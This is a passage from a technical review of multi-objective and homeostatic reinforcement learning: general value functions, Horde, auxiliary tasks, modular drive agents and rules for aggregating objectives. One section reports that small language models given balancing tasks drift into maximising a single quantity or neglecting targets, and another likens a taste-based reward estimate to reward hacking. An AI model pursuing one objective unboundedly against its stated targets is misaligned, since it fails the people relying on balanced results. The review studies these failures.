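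### Horde: many learners, one stream of experience

Horde is an architecture of many independent learners, which Sutton and colleagues call demons. Every demon receives the same features of the robot's sensor readings and learns from the same experience, but each has its own GVF. A prediction demon learns the value of a policy that the designer specifies, while a control demon learns its own policy for maximizing its cumulant.

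Demons can use each other's predictions. One might learn how likely the robot is to bump into something within a few seconds of moving at random, which is roughly what it means to be near an obstacle. A second demon could use that prediction as its terminal reward, and so predict whether following a wall to its end will leave the robot near an obstacle.

A robot can do only one thing at a time, but its demons may concern thousands of policies. If a demon could learn only while the robot followed that demon's policy from start to finish, the demons would have to take turns. Off-policy learning avoids this, because a demon can learn from any short stretch in which the robot happens to act as the demon's policy would. The demon weights each step by the ratio

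$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}$$

where $b$ is the policy the robot is actually following. If the robot chooses among five actions with equal probability, a demon for "always drive forward" gives each forward step a weight of 5 and ignores all the others.

Ordinary temporal-difference learning can diverge on off-policy data when the agent computes its values from shared weights instead of storing them in a table. The update moves an estimate towards a target as though the target were fixed, but the same weights produce both. Raising the estimate can therefore raise the target too, and the data may lack the later steps that would correct the error.

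Gradient temporal-difference methods add a correction. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, used one called GTD(λ). In its simplest form, with λ = 0, a prediction is the weighted sum $u \cdot \varphi$ of the current features $\varphi$. If $\varphi'$ are the features on the next step, the updates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta &= c + \gamma\, u \cdot \varphi' - u \cdot \varphi \\
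u &\leftarrow u + \eta\,\rho\,[\,\delta\,\varphi - \gamma\,(h \cdot \varphi)\,\varphi'\,] \\
h &\leftarrow h + \eta'\,[\,\rho\,\delta - h \cdot \varphi\,]\,\varphi
\end{aligned}$$

Without the term containing $h$, the second line is ordinary temporal-difference learning. The extra learned weights $h$ estimate the average error in states like the current one, and the correction uses this estimate to account for the update's effect on the target. With suitable step sizes, the method converges off-policy, and its computation per step grows linearly with the number of features. Horde used a related algorithm, GQ(λ), which learns action values.

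Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a small wheeled robot with many sensors. One demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning on carpet, and it adjusted its prediction when the researchers held the robot in the air and then when they put it on a wooden floor. In another test, eight control demons, each aiming to maximise a different sensor reading, all learned near-optimal policies from the same 100,000 steps of random spinning. Learning one such policy by following it took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight took four times as long as learning one, and the same data could have trained many more.

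### Thousands of predictions on one robot

The early Horde tests used few demons at a time. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) scaled up the number of predictions, but for a single policy. The Critterbot followed the walls of a two-metre pen while a laptop learned 2,160 predictions. The cumulants were its 53 sensors and 487 randomly chosen features, each predicted at four time scales between 0.1 and 8 seconds.

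The robot passed a bright lamp on each lap, and its eight-second prediction for one light sensor rose and fell before the sensor's reading did. Modayil and colleagues later used the recorded data to calculate the best prediction possible with the same features, and compared the robot's prediction with it. This comparison separates errors due to too little learning from errors due to poor features. The gap between the two predictions had almost disappeared by the end of the run, which lasted over three hours, and most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes.

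White and colleagues then scaled up off-policy learning on the same kind of robot. In their first experiment, the robot made 795 predictions, one for each combination of 53 sensors, three time scales and five policies. Each policy repeated a single action. The robot moved at random but regularly switched to one of the five policies for five seconds so that the researchers could check the predictions directly. In the second experiment, it learned about 1,000 randomly generated policies, too many to test in this way.

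| Experiment | Predictions | Policies | Computing time per 100 ms step | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modayil and colleagues | 2,160 | 1 | 55 ms | Light prediction close to the best the features allowed |
| White and colleagues, tested policies | 795 | 5 | 45 ms | On average, better than a constant guess |
| White and colleagues, untested policies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 85 ms | Falling estimate of training error |

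The evidence of speed is stronger than the evidence of accuracy. Beating a constant guess is weak evidence of accuracy, although the scoring was harsh on signals that never varied during the tests, which it counted as completely unexplained. For the 1,000 policies, White and colleagues tracked an estimate of the error that GTD(λ) minimises, which can fall to zero even if the features are too poor for accurate predictions. This error and the directly measured error fell together when they compared the two on 265 predictions, so it is a reasonable sign of progress, but it doesn't show how accurate the 1,000 predictions were. Some earlier runs with larger step sizes diverged.

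### When a prediction acts as a drive

A robot can predict bumper contact accurately and still hit walls, because the prediction affects behaviour only if the robot uses it to choose actions. How the robot uses it determines whether the prediction acts as a drive or only as information.

The simplest way to connect GVFs to behaviour is to use their predictions as inputs to the policy. A robot that predicts both its time to impact and its time to stop could brake when the two get close. Sutton and colleagues suggested varying behaviour based on these predictions, but didn't build such a system. White and colleagues describe a version of Horde in which the predictions from one step become features for the next. A GVF used this way only provides information, so if the designers reversed the sign of its cumulant and retrained the robot, the policy could learn the opposite weight for that input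 and behave as before.

Animals also learn predictions that do not immediately affect their behaviour. Modayil and colleagues cite experiments on sensory preconditioning, in which animals learn that one neutral stimulus predicts another. The learning shows up in behaviour only after the experimenter connects one of the stimuli to a response.

GVFs can also serve as auxiliary tasks, which are extra learning problems that train the network layers that the policy uses. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known example, UNREAL, an agent built on the actor-critic algorithm A3C. UNREAL divides the centre of the screen into a 20 × 20 grid and, for each cell, learns action values for changing the pixels there as much as possible. UNREAL never uses these values to choose actions, but learning them pushes the shared layers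 to represent what the agent can affect.

UNREAL has two other auxiliary tasks. One is to predict from three frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero, using a training set in which half the examples have a reward. The other gives the ordinary value function extra training on recent experience. On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, while A3C alone averaged 54%. It also reached A3C's best performance about ten times faster. Adding each task by itself improved A3C's performance, and combining them improved it further.

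Auxiliary tasks affect behaviour indirectly, because the policy depends on the features they shape. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises the possibility that too much weight on pixel control could bias the features towards whatever changes most on the screen, and so lead the agent towards random-looking states. This would be a side effect of the distorted features, since the agent would still not be choosing actions to change pixels.

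A GVF becomes a drive when the agent chooses actions to increase it. Sutton and colleagues gave control of the Critterbot to a demon that had learned, from 8.5 hours of random driving, to maximise the reading of the front light sensor. The robot typically turned around and drove straight to the lamp. Reversing the sign of the cumulant would train it to avoid light instead. UNREAL used pixel control only to shape features, but in *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) the agent pursues it as a goal. One part of the agent sets subgoals, such as changing a particular area of the screen, and another part acts to achieve them.

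By this standard, the reward heads in the previous section and the curiosity head in Random Network Distillation are drives, because the agent uses their values to choose actions or to train its policy. A head that only makes predictions can have the same formula and network. To find out whether an agent with a head labelled "damage" is trying to avoid damage, someone inspecting it therefore has to check how the head is connected to the policy, because the head's output shows only how much damage the agent expects.

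### Accurate but useless predictions

Combining every sensor with every policy and time scale would produce millions of GVFs, and an agent could learn most of them accurately without improving at its task. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that they had made "only suggestive comments" about how to use such knowledge, and called this an important limitation.

Learning about irrelevant signals can hurt performance when it shares a network with the policy. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained A3C to reconstruct its visual input, a task that is not a GVF but raises the same problem. The agent learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than plain A3C. The researchers suspected that reconstruction put too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the image. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best.

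Part of their answer to the objection is that learning to control something teaches skills with many uses. In their example, a baby that tries to see as much red as possible has to learn to bring red objects closer, to move towards them and to cry until its parents fetch one. These skills are all useful for other goals, and the baby would need none of them just to describe the red in the current image.

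Another answer is to choose the cumulants better. Designers usually pick them by hand, as with the Critterbot's sensors and UNREAL's grid cells. The Ms. Pac-Man agent of van Seijen and colleagues added a GVF for each new position, but the designers had decided in advance that positions were worth predicting. Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, left that decision to a second network, which they trained as follows:

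1. The second network computes a set of cumulants, and in some experiments their discounts, from the next few observations. This requires waiting for those observations, but the agent needs the cumulants only during training.
2. The main network makes several updates, usually ten, in which it learns to predict those cumulants while also learning its policy.
3. The algorithm measures the main task's loss over those updates and calculates how small changes to the second network would have reduced it. It then adjusts the second network in that direction.

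The last step uses a meta-gradient, which is computed by differentiating through the learning process. It favours cumulants that are useful to learn about, regardless of how easy they are to predict.

In the strictest test, the shared layers learned only from the predictions, with no training signal from the main task. The agent still found optimal policies in two simple grid worlds. On Atari games it learned more slowly than the standard agent but eventually matched it, whereas it learned almost nothing when hand-designed tasks such as pixel control replaced the predictions. In one of the grid worlds, the agent's final policy was useless when the meta-gradient covered only one or two updates. Two predictions were not enough, and 128 slowed learning.

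The results were more mixed when the main task also trained the shared layers, as it normally would. Veeriah and colleagues picked out the ten Atari games where pixel control had helped most. Discovered GVFs brought large gains over the standard agent in six, small gains in two and losses in two. No auxiliary task improved on the standard agent in all 57 games. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) applies the same idea to trading and reports higher returns than its baselines on four stock indices.

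In *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data*, Modayil and Abbas (2023) used a simpler method of choosing cumulants. They tested it on a game of many small boards, each with a falling ball and a paddle to catch it. Every action goes to all the boards at once, and the agent receives the game's state as a long list of bits in no helpful order. Some of these bits switch on shortly before a reward arrives.

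Their algorithm, Nibbler, first learns a simple linear prediction of the next reward. The bits with the largest weights become the cumulants of new GVFs. For each GVF, Nibbler finds the bits most useful for predicting it, which tend to come from the same board, and trains a small network on those bits alone. The features from all the small networks then become inputs for the main learner, which chooses the actions. Training time grew in proportion to the number of bits, even though the number of possible states grew exponentially. Nibbler also reliably did better than a conventional deep learning agent.

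Both methods weaken the objection, but they select predictions that help with the current reward, which may exclude knowledge that would be useful only for a later task. Meta-gradient discovery also makes the predictions harder to interpret. A prediction of bumper contact has a clear meaning, but a discovered cumulant is the output of another network, and someone would have to work out what it measures before using the prediction to explain anything.

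### Choosing actions that improve many predictions

Off-policy learning lets an agent learn about actions it rarely takes, but its estimates will be poor if it has little data on those actions. The Horde experiments used fixed behaviour, such as random driving. *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations* (Jain, Hanna and Precup, 2024) introduces GVFExplorer, a method that adapts the agent's behaviour to the predictions it is trying to learn.

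The method relies on a basic fact about averages: the more a quantity varies, the more samples are needed to estimate its mean. Let $M_i(s,a)$ be the variance of the discounted total of cumulant $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi_i$ be the policy for that GVF. GVFExplorer chooses actions with probability

$$b(a \mid s) \propto \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \pi_i(a \mid s)^2\, M_i(s,a)}$$

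Suppose an agent has two GVFs, both for a policy that goes left or right with equal probability. After going left the variances are 5 and 4, and after going right they are 1 and 0. The agent weights left by $\sqrt{0.25 \times 9} = 1.5$ and right by $\sqrt{0.25 \times 1} = 0.5$, so it goes left 75% of the time. It learns the variances with a second network, also by bootstrapping, and updates its behaviour as the estimates change.

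Jain and colleagues compared GVFExplorer with several alternatives in simulated grid worlds, including following each GVF's policy in turn. After the same amount of experience, GVFExplorer's average squared error was 29% to 91% lower than the best alternative's. The improvement was smallest in the largest test, which had 40 GVFs. When the GVFs' policies already led fairly directly to the places that mattered, following them in turn was just as accurate and needed less data.

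The predictions now influence what the agent does, but differently from a drive. An agent with a GVF for electric shocks would spend more time where the total shock is hard to predict, whether it is high or low on average, and would ignore a place where it always receives the same severe shock. Measuring a cumulant in units ten times smaller would also multiply its variance by 100, so the agent would spend far more of its time sampling that signal. Jain and colleagues did not test cumulants with very different ranges, and suggested that designers may need to calibrate them first.

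## Agents with several bodily needs

The drives described so far have no upper limit. An agent with a food head always prefers more food, and a light-seeking robot always prefers more light. But an agent with bodily needs has to keep several quantities near their ideal levels, a task known as homeostasis. Too much food or warmth can be as harmful as too little, and the value of a meal depends on how hungry the agent is.

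### Reward as a reduction in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. Their agent has internal variables $h_1, \dots, h_N$, such as blood sugar and body temperature, and each has an ideal level, or set point, $h_i^*$. The agent's drive $D$ measures how far the variables are from their set points, and its reward is the amount by which drive falls in one step:

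$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The exponents $n$ and $m$ control how steeply drive rises with distance from the set point. If $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive from a single need is the square of that distance.

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3. A hungry agent with an energy level of 4 is 6 units short, so its drive is 6² = 36. The meal leaves it 3 units short, with a drive of 9, so the reward is 36 − 9 = 27. The same meal takes an agent at 9 to 12, which is further from the set point, so its drive rises from 1 to 4 and the reward is −3. The hungry agent also prefers a certain meal to a coin toss between no food and a double meal, which gives the same amount of food on average but an average reward of only 18.

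The reward for a meal also depends on the agent's other needs. If the hungry agent is also 8 units short of water, the meal lowers its total drive from 73.4 to 64.6, for a reward of 8.8 instead of 27. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect because animals show it. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But the reward is then no longer a food term plus a water term, so the rule that component values add up to the total value doesn't apply. The exception is $m = 1$, which removes the root and makes drive a plain sum over needs.

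An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, with nearer times counting for more. To see why, add up the discounted rewards and collect the terms for each time step:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big[D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})\big] = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive $D(H_0)$, so it can increase the left-hand side only by reducing the discounted sum of future drives on the right. This depends on discounting, because with $\gamma = 1$ the intermediate drives cancel over a finite episode and only the first and last remain. An agent that nearly starved and then recovered would then score the same as one that never went hungry.

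The formula also keeps the agent from gaining reward by starving itself before each meal, as it could if it were rewarded for eating when hungry but not penalized for becoming hungry. Letting energy fall from the set point to 6 units below it gives a reward of −36, and restoring it on the next step gives back only 0.9 × 36 = 32.4 after discounting.

Because the agent learns values, it can act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a cue before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the animals learned to warm up in advance, so their temperature fell less and less after the injections. When the cue came without ethanol, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response, which a controller that only reacts to deviations, like a thermostat, would not learn.

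The theory also allows for an error that resembles reward hacking. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin assume the brain uses taste to estimate how much a food will reduce drive, and computes the reward from that estimate. This would explain why animals want saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. The link between reward and a healthy body holds only if the estimate is unbiased.

In the original theory, the body changes only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach its set points once and then do nothing. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) added internal variables that drift by themselves and fatigue that forces the agent to rest. The simulated agent started with no knowledge of how its body worked and learned to regulate it.

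### One network or one sub-agent per need

Homeostatic reward combines all the needs into one number before the agent learns from it. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests an alternative that gives each need its own sub-agent and combines the sub-agents' values when choosing an action.

Their agent lived in a grid world with four resources, one concentrated around each corner of a square. It could move in four directions and observed its four internal levels and the resources in the 3 × 3 cells around it. Each level began at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps. The resources never ran out, and a level at its set point took 1,250 steps to fall to zero, so an agent that had learned the resources' locations had plenty of time to move between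 them.

The single-network agent was a DQN that learned from the reduction in total drive, with the exponents 4 and 2 used above. The modular agent had four smaller networks. Each received the same observations as the DQN, but its reward was the reduction in drive for one need. The agent added up the four networks' values and took the action with the highest total. Urgent needs have more influence without hand-set weights, because the same amount of food earns a larger reward when the agent is hungrier.

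The two agents had the same total number of trainable parameters, about 1.09 million. The researchers tuned the discount factor for the DQN, settled on 0.5, and used the same value for the modular agent. If this choice favoured either agent, it favoured the DQN. They measured stability by adding up the distances of the four levels from their set points and averaging this sum over the second half of the agent's life.

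The first experiment varied how long the agents explored by taking random actions. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% over 1 to 10,000 steps, depending on the run. Longer exploration made the DQN more stable but made almost no difference to the modular agent, which did at least as well as the best DQNs even with the shortest exploration period.

The second experiment tested how well the agents adapted to change. Halfway through, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced, and tracked the other three. The modular agent kept those three stable, while the DQN's were disturbed and did not clearly recover. Even before the change, the DQN had overshot its set points and taken longer to settle.

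The same researchers' later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various environments, including changing ones. Modular agents also coped better with a growing number of needs.

### Where the advantage comes from

Dulberg and colleagues propose that competition between sub-agents produces exploration as a by-product. When the agent is thirsty, the water sub-agent's values dominate and lead the agent to places the food sub-agent would not have chosen. The food sub-agent still learns from these visits because Q-learning is off-policy.

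The first experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. The DQN also has four competing needs, and staying near water no longer brings reward once its water level is high enough, so changing needs should make it move around the grid too. A more direct test would be to train a single network on the experience that a modular agent collects. If the single network then did equally well, exploration would explain the difference, and if it did not, the more likely cause would be that four small value functions are easier to learn than one complicated one. Analyses in the 2023 paper point to both causes.

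A further difficulty is that the two agents in the 2022 experiments had different rewards. This matters most in the second experiment. If all four levels are 1 unit below their set points and the agent raises its food level by 0.1, the published formulas give the food sub-agent a reward of 0.19 and the DQN a reward of 0.088. If the water level is instead fixed at 20, which is 15 units above its set point, the food sub-agent's reward for the same improvement is still 0.19, but the DQN's falls to 0.0008.

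This is an extreme case of thirst's effect on the value of a meal. The agent cannot change the fixed level, but that level shrinks the reward for meeting every other need. The DQN therefore had both an unfamiliar input and a reward signal more than 100 times weaker, while only the input changed for the sub-agents. Some or all of the modular agent's robustness may come from the drive formula instead of the separate networks.

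Setting $m = 1$ and $n = 2$ for the DQN would be a fairer control, because its reward would then equal the sum of the four sub-agents' rewards. Both agents would have the same objective, so any remaining difference would be due to how they learn.

The exploration results suggest that a well-tuned single network nearly matches the modular agent when the world stays the same. In that setting, the modular agent's clearest advantage was that it needed no tuning. The DQN explored only by acting at random, which is a crude method. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in their review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, suggest adding rewards for novelty to homeostatic agents. A single network with such rewards would be a stronger competitor to the modular agent than the DQN was.

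The modular design also has a weakness that these experiments were unlikely to reveal. Each sub-agent bootstraps from its own best next action, and this rule left Pac-Boy stuck at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.4. Dulberg and colleagues tried the DQN with a range of discount factors but compared the two designs only at 0.5, so their results may not carry over to tasks that require planning further ahead.

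### Needs that interact and needs that act as weights

The four needs in the grid world were independent, because eating changed only the food level. In real bodies, needs can affect each other. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an infection, where the body raises its temperature to fight the invader. Temperature moves away from its set point so that another variable can return to its own, which reduces the total deviation over time. An agent with a single value function can learn to do this. It is harder with locally greedy sub-agents, because the temperature sub-agent's estimate is calculated as if the agent will start cooling down on the next step, and so understates the temperature deviation the fever will cause.

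According to the review, which Gutkin co-wrote, researchers have extended homeostatic agents to camera images, continuous movement and real-world robots. In simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to reach food. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to long-term eating habits.

Another design uses a linear reward whose weights depend on the agent's bodily state. In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, an agent moves between four rooms that provide water, food, sleep and play. Its reward is the weighted sum $\sum_i \mu_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is what the room provides and $\mu_i$ is the agent's current motivation for it. Each motivation grows by 1 per step up to a limit and resets to zero when the agent enters the matching room. The agent might stay in one room, alternate between two or keep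 moving through all four. Unlike a set point, this rule does not penalize excess, because a satisfied need has a weight of zero rather than a negative one.

An agent with set points also needs information that ordinary value heads don't provide. Suppose the agent is 3 units short of food, and one plan delivers exactly 3 units while another delivers either 0 or 6 with equal probability. A food head that predicts the average total gives both plans a value of 3, but the first plan ends at the set point and the second always ends 3 units away. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) therefore treats homeostasis as a problem about the whole distribution of future totals. The agent tracks its current deviation $c_0$ and looks for the policy that minimises the expected size of $c_0 + G$, where $G$ is the vector of everything it will receive.

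### Language models on balancing tasks

A prompt can also give a language model agent several needs to balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple tasks that lasted many steps. In one, the model had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In others, it had to keep one or several quantities near a target. In the last type, more of everything was better, but each extra unit was worth less, so the best strategy was to divide effort between the objectives.

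The models understood the objectives and often acted sensibly for many steps, but then they began to ignore targets and keep increasing a quantity they were supposed to hold steady, or to pursue one objective and neglect the rest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that confusion alone does not explain this, because confused behaviour would not resemble maximisation so consistently.

The tasks reported each objective separately, so the failures did not come from combining the scores into a total. But the two models only read the scores as text, and the experiment did not train a value head or a policy on them. It therefore tested whether information about several needs is enough to produce balanced behaviour, and for these models it was not.

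It is less clear that the models had come to pursue a single objective. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also observed oscillations in which the models imitated their own earlier actions. A model that copies its recent actions could keep consuming a resource long after reaching the target, without aiming to maximise anything. Removing the earlier actions from the prompt, while keeping the current levels and targets, would help distinguish the two explanations.

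## Combining the components into one decision

An agent may store many component values, but it can take only one action at a time. The choice is easy when one option is at least as good as the others on every component. At the junction, the risky option (10, −3) is better on food and the safe option (6, 0) is better on shock, so the agent has to trade one against the other, and its choice implies a ranking of the two options.

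The aggregation rule supplies that ranking. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even among methods designed for several rewards, the principal approaches optimise a single objective built from the separate rewards. There are many ways to build that objective, and two agents with identical value heads can behave very differently under different aggregation rules.

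### Weighted and normalised sums

In a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the value of component $i$, each extra unit of component $i$ adds $w_i$ to the total, however much of it the agent already has. The weights have to account for units as well as importance, or a component measured in large numbers will dominate the sum. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* (Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert) lists calibrating the weights among the field's unsolved problems.

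The Ms. Pac-Man agent of van Seijen and colleagues at first added up the values from its heads, multiplying each object's reachability, a number between 0 and 1, by 10 for a pellet and by −1,000 for a ghost. Scores climbed to about 10,000 during training and then began to fall. The researchers found that the agent had trouble finishing levels. Once only a few pellets remained, the ghost values outweighed the pellet values, so the agent stayed away from ghosts instead of eating, and more training made this worse.

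In an invented example, one distant pellet is left, and moving towards it raises the pellet's number by 0.02, which adds 0.2 points. If the same move raises a faraway ghost's number by 0.001, that subtracts 1 point, so the agent turns back. With 100 pellets in that direction, the move would have added 20 points and the agent would have gone ahead.

The researchers fixed the problem by rescaling the total from the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost multiplier to −10. The best direction for points can now score up to 1 even when a single pellet is left, while the faraway ghost subtracts only 0.01. A ghost close enough to raise its number by 0.2 subtracts 2, so the agent still avoids it. After this change, scores kept rising. The original heads' estimates of danger were probably also too high, because they were based on random movement, and a random walker runs into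 ghosts that the agent would avoid.

Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, rescales every head separately before adding them:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \min_b Q_i(s,b)}{\max_b Q_i(s,b) - \min_b Q_i(s,b)}$$

Each head now gives 0 to its worst action and 1 to its best. Some methods for training language models normalise each component's advantages for a similar reason. The rescaling removes the units but also removes information about how much the choice matters. A head whose values are 5.00 and 5.01 has as much influence as one whose values are 0 and 1,000.

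Adding the rescaled values can also produce a bad compromise. In Tajmajer's example, a robot vacuum cleaner approaches a wall and can turn left, go straight or turn right. One head scores these actions 0, 0.6 and 1, and another scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. The totals are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the robot goes straight into the wall, although neither head gave that action its highest score.

Tajmajer gave each head an extra output that estimates how close the agent is to any reward or penalty of that head's kind, and used it as a weight that changes from state to state. The collision head, for example, counts for more near a wall. In a simulated cleaning task with ten settings of the user's priorities, the agent with these weights earned more total reward than the agent without them in four settings and less in six.

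### Rules that favour balance

Weighted sums have another limitation, which no choice of weights can fix. Suppose a delivery robot serves two villages and has three possible policies. The first delivers ten meals a day to one village and none to the other, the second does the reverse, and the third delivers four to each.

| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
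| Weighted sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4 |

For any non-negative weights, the larger of $10w_1$ and $10w_2$ is at least $5(w_1 + w_2)$, which is more than the balanced policy's score of $4(w_1 + w_2)$. Linear weighting therefore always selects a one-village policy. On a graph of the three policies, (4, 4) lies below the straight line joining the other two. As Vamplew and colleagues note, no linear weighting selects a policy below such a line, even if no other policy is better on every component. If the balanced policy delivered six meals to each village, it would lie above the line, and equal weights would select it.

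The minimum selects the balanced policy, but it gives no credit for improving anything except the worst component. A soft minimum gives the other components a little influence:

$$-\frac{1}{k} \log \sum_i e^{-k x_i}$$

A larger $k$ brings it closer to the true minimum. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025) uses a related family of rules, the power means:

$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

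With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it ranks options as the product does, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. A designer can therefore use a single number to adjust how much balance matters. In the delivery example, the balanced policy ranks first once $p$ falls below about 0.76.

These rules still have the calibration problem. A minimum compares the components directly, so if one village's food is measured in grams and the other's in meals, the village measured in meals will almost always count as worse off. Fulfillment Priority Logic normalises the objectives first. Changing the units doesn't affect how a product ranks the options, but a product fails with negative values, since two losses of 3 multiply to positive 9.

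Another option is to apply a concave function to each component, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last, and then add the results. The square root in the table is an example. Smith and colleagues designed a transform for moral choices that gives gains diminishing returns and makes losses grow exponentially. One function with this shape is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(1 + x) & x \ge 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

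At the junction, the risky option scores 2.4 for food and −19.1 for shock, while the safe one scores 1.9 and 0, so the agent takes the safe one. An agent with many components and a steep penalty for losses might never act, because almost every action makes some component worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that this could be a good time for the agent to ask a person.

### Averages, episodes and why bootstrapping fails

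As a fourth policy, the delivery robot could toss a coin each morning and take ten meals to whichever village wins. Each village then gets five meals a day on average, which is better for both than four. But each day, one of them gets nothing.

Whether the coin toss beats the balanced policy depends on where the designer applies the rule:

$$f(\mathbb{E}[G_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}[G_m]) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(G_1, \dots, G_m)]$$

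The left-hand formula applies the rule to the average returns, so with the minimum as the rule, the coin toss scores 5 and wins. The right-hand formula applies the rule to each day's return and then averages the results, so the coin toss scores 0 and the balanced policy wins with 4. The average matters if the villages can store food, but each day matters if the food spoils overnight. For a weighted sum, the two formulas are equal.

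Ordinary bootstrapping fails when a nonlinear rule is applied to each episode's total rewards. Bootstrapping works when past rewards add the same amount to every option, because the best action then depends only on the current state. Suppose the rule is to maximize the smaller of the two totals, and the robot has one trip left, on which it can deliver either (2, 2) or (0, 3). If the robot has delivered nothing yet, (2, 2) is better. But if it has already delivered (5, 0), the totals would be (7, 2) and (5, 3), so (0, 3) is better. A value function that receives only the robot's location cannot rank the two options correctly in both cases.

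The usual fix is to include the totals so far in the state and give the agent the minimum as a reward when the day ends. Ordinary bootstrapping then works again, but the agent has many more states to learn about. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for an agent that dislikes variation. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so it has to remember what that was.

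Running totals don't help when the rule applies to averages. What the robot should do after heads depends on what it would do after tails, but Q-learning chooses the best action in each state separately. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, sketch a way around this for any differentiable rule $U$. The heads learn the current policy's average returns $J_i$ in the ordinary way, and the agent changes its policy in the direction

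$$\nabla_\theta U(J_1, \dots, J_m) = \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\, \nabla_\theta J_i$$

This is a weighted sum whose weights change as the policy improves. Under the product rule, if the two villages' current averages are 2 and 8, the neglected village gets a weight of 8 and the other gets a weight of 2.

A designer can also transform the reward at every step. Bootstrapping still works, because the result is another reward, but the goal changes. Under the function $f$ above, losing 3 units and regaining them on the next step scores −17.7 if the agent transforms each reward and 0 if it transforms the total. Smith and colleagues instead transform the $Q$-values when choosing an action. According to a comment under their post, transforming the rewards gives more cautious behaviour but slower learning.

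### Strict priorities and learned penalties

A designer who wants one component to take priority over the others can use a lexicographic rule, which compares options on the most important component and uses the next one only to break ties. Exact ties are rare among learned values, so the lower-priority component would hardly ever matter. A threshold solves this by treating all values at or above some level as equally good. If the first village needs at least three meals, then (10, 0) and (4, 4) tie on the first component, and (4, 4) wins because it gives the second village more.

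Combining a threshold with a sum is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses nine yes-or-no criteria, five of which have priority, to train a language model to write research ideas. If an idea meets at least four of the five priority criteria, its reward is the number of priority criteria it meets; otherwise, it is the total number of criteria it meets. Under the published formula, an idea that meets all nine criteria scores 5, but one that fails two priority criteria and meets the other seven scores 7.

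A constraint is another way to limit one component while maximising the rest. Suppose the agent should get as much food as it can at the junction while keeping its average shock to at most 1. The best policy is to take the risky option a third of the time, which gives 7.33 units of food and 1 unit of shock on average.

The standard method turns the limit into a penalty and learns how large the penalty should be. It uses two critics, one for the reward and one for the cost, which here is shock counted as a positive number. The agent trains its policy on a combined advantage and adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ as it goes:

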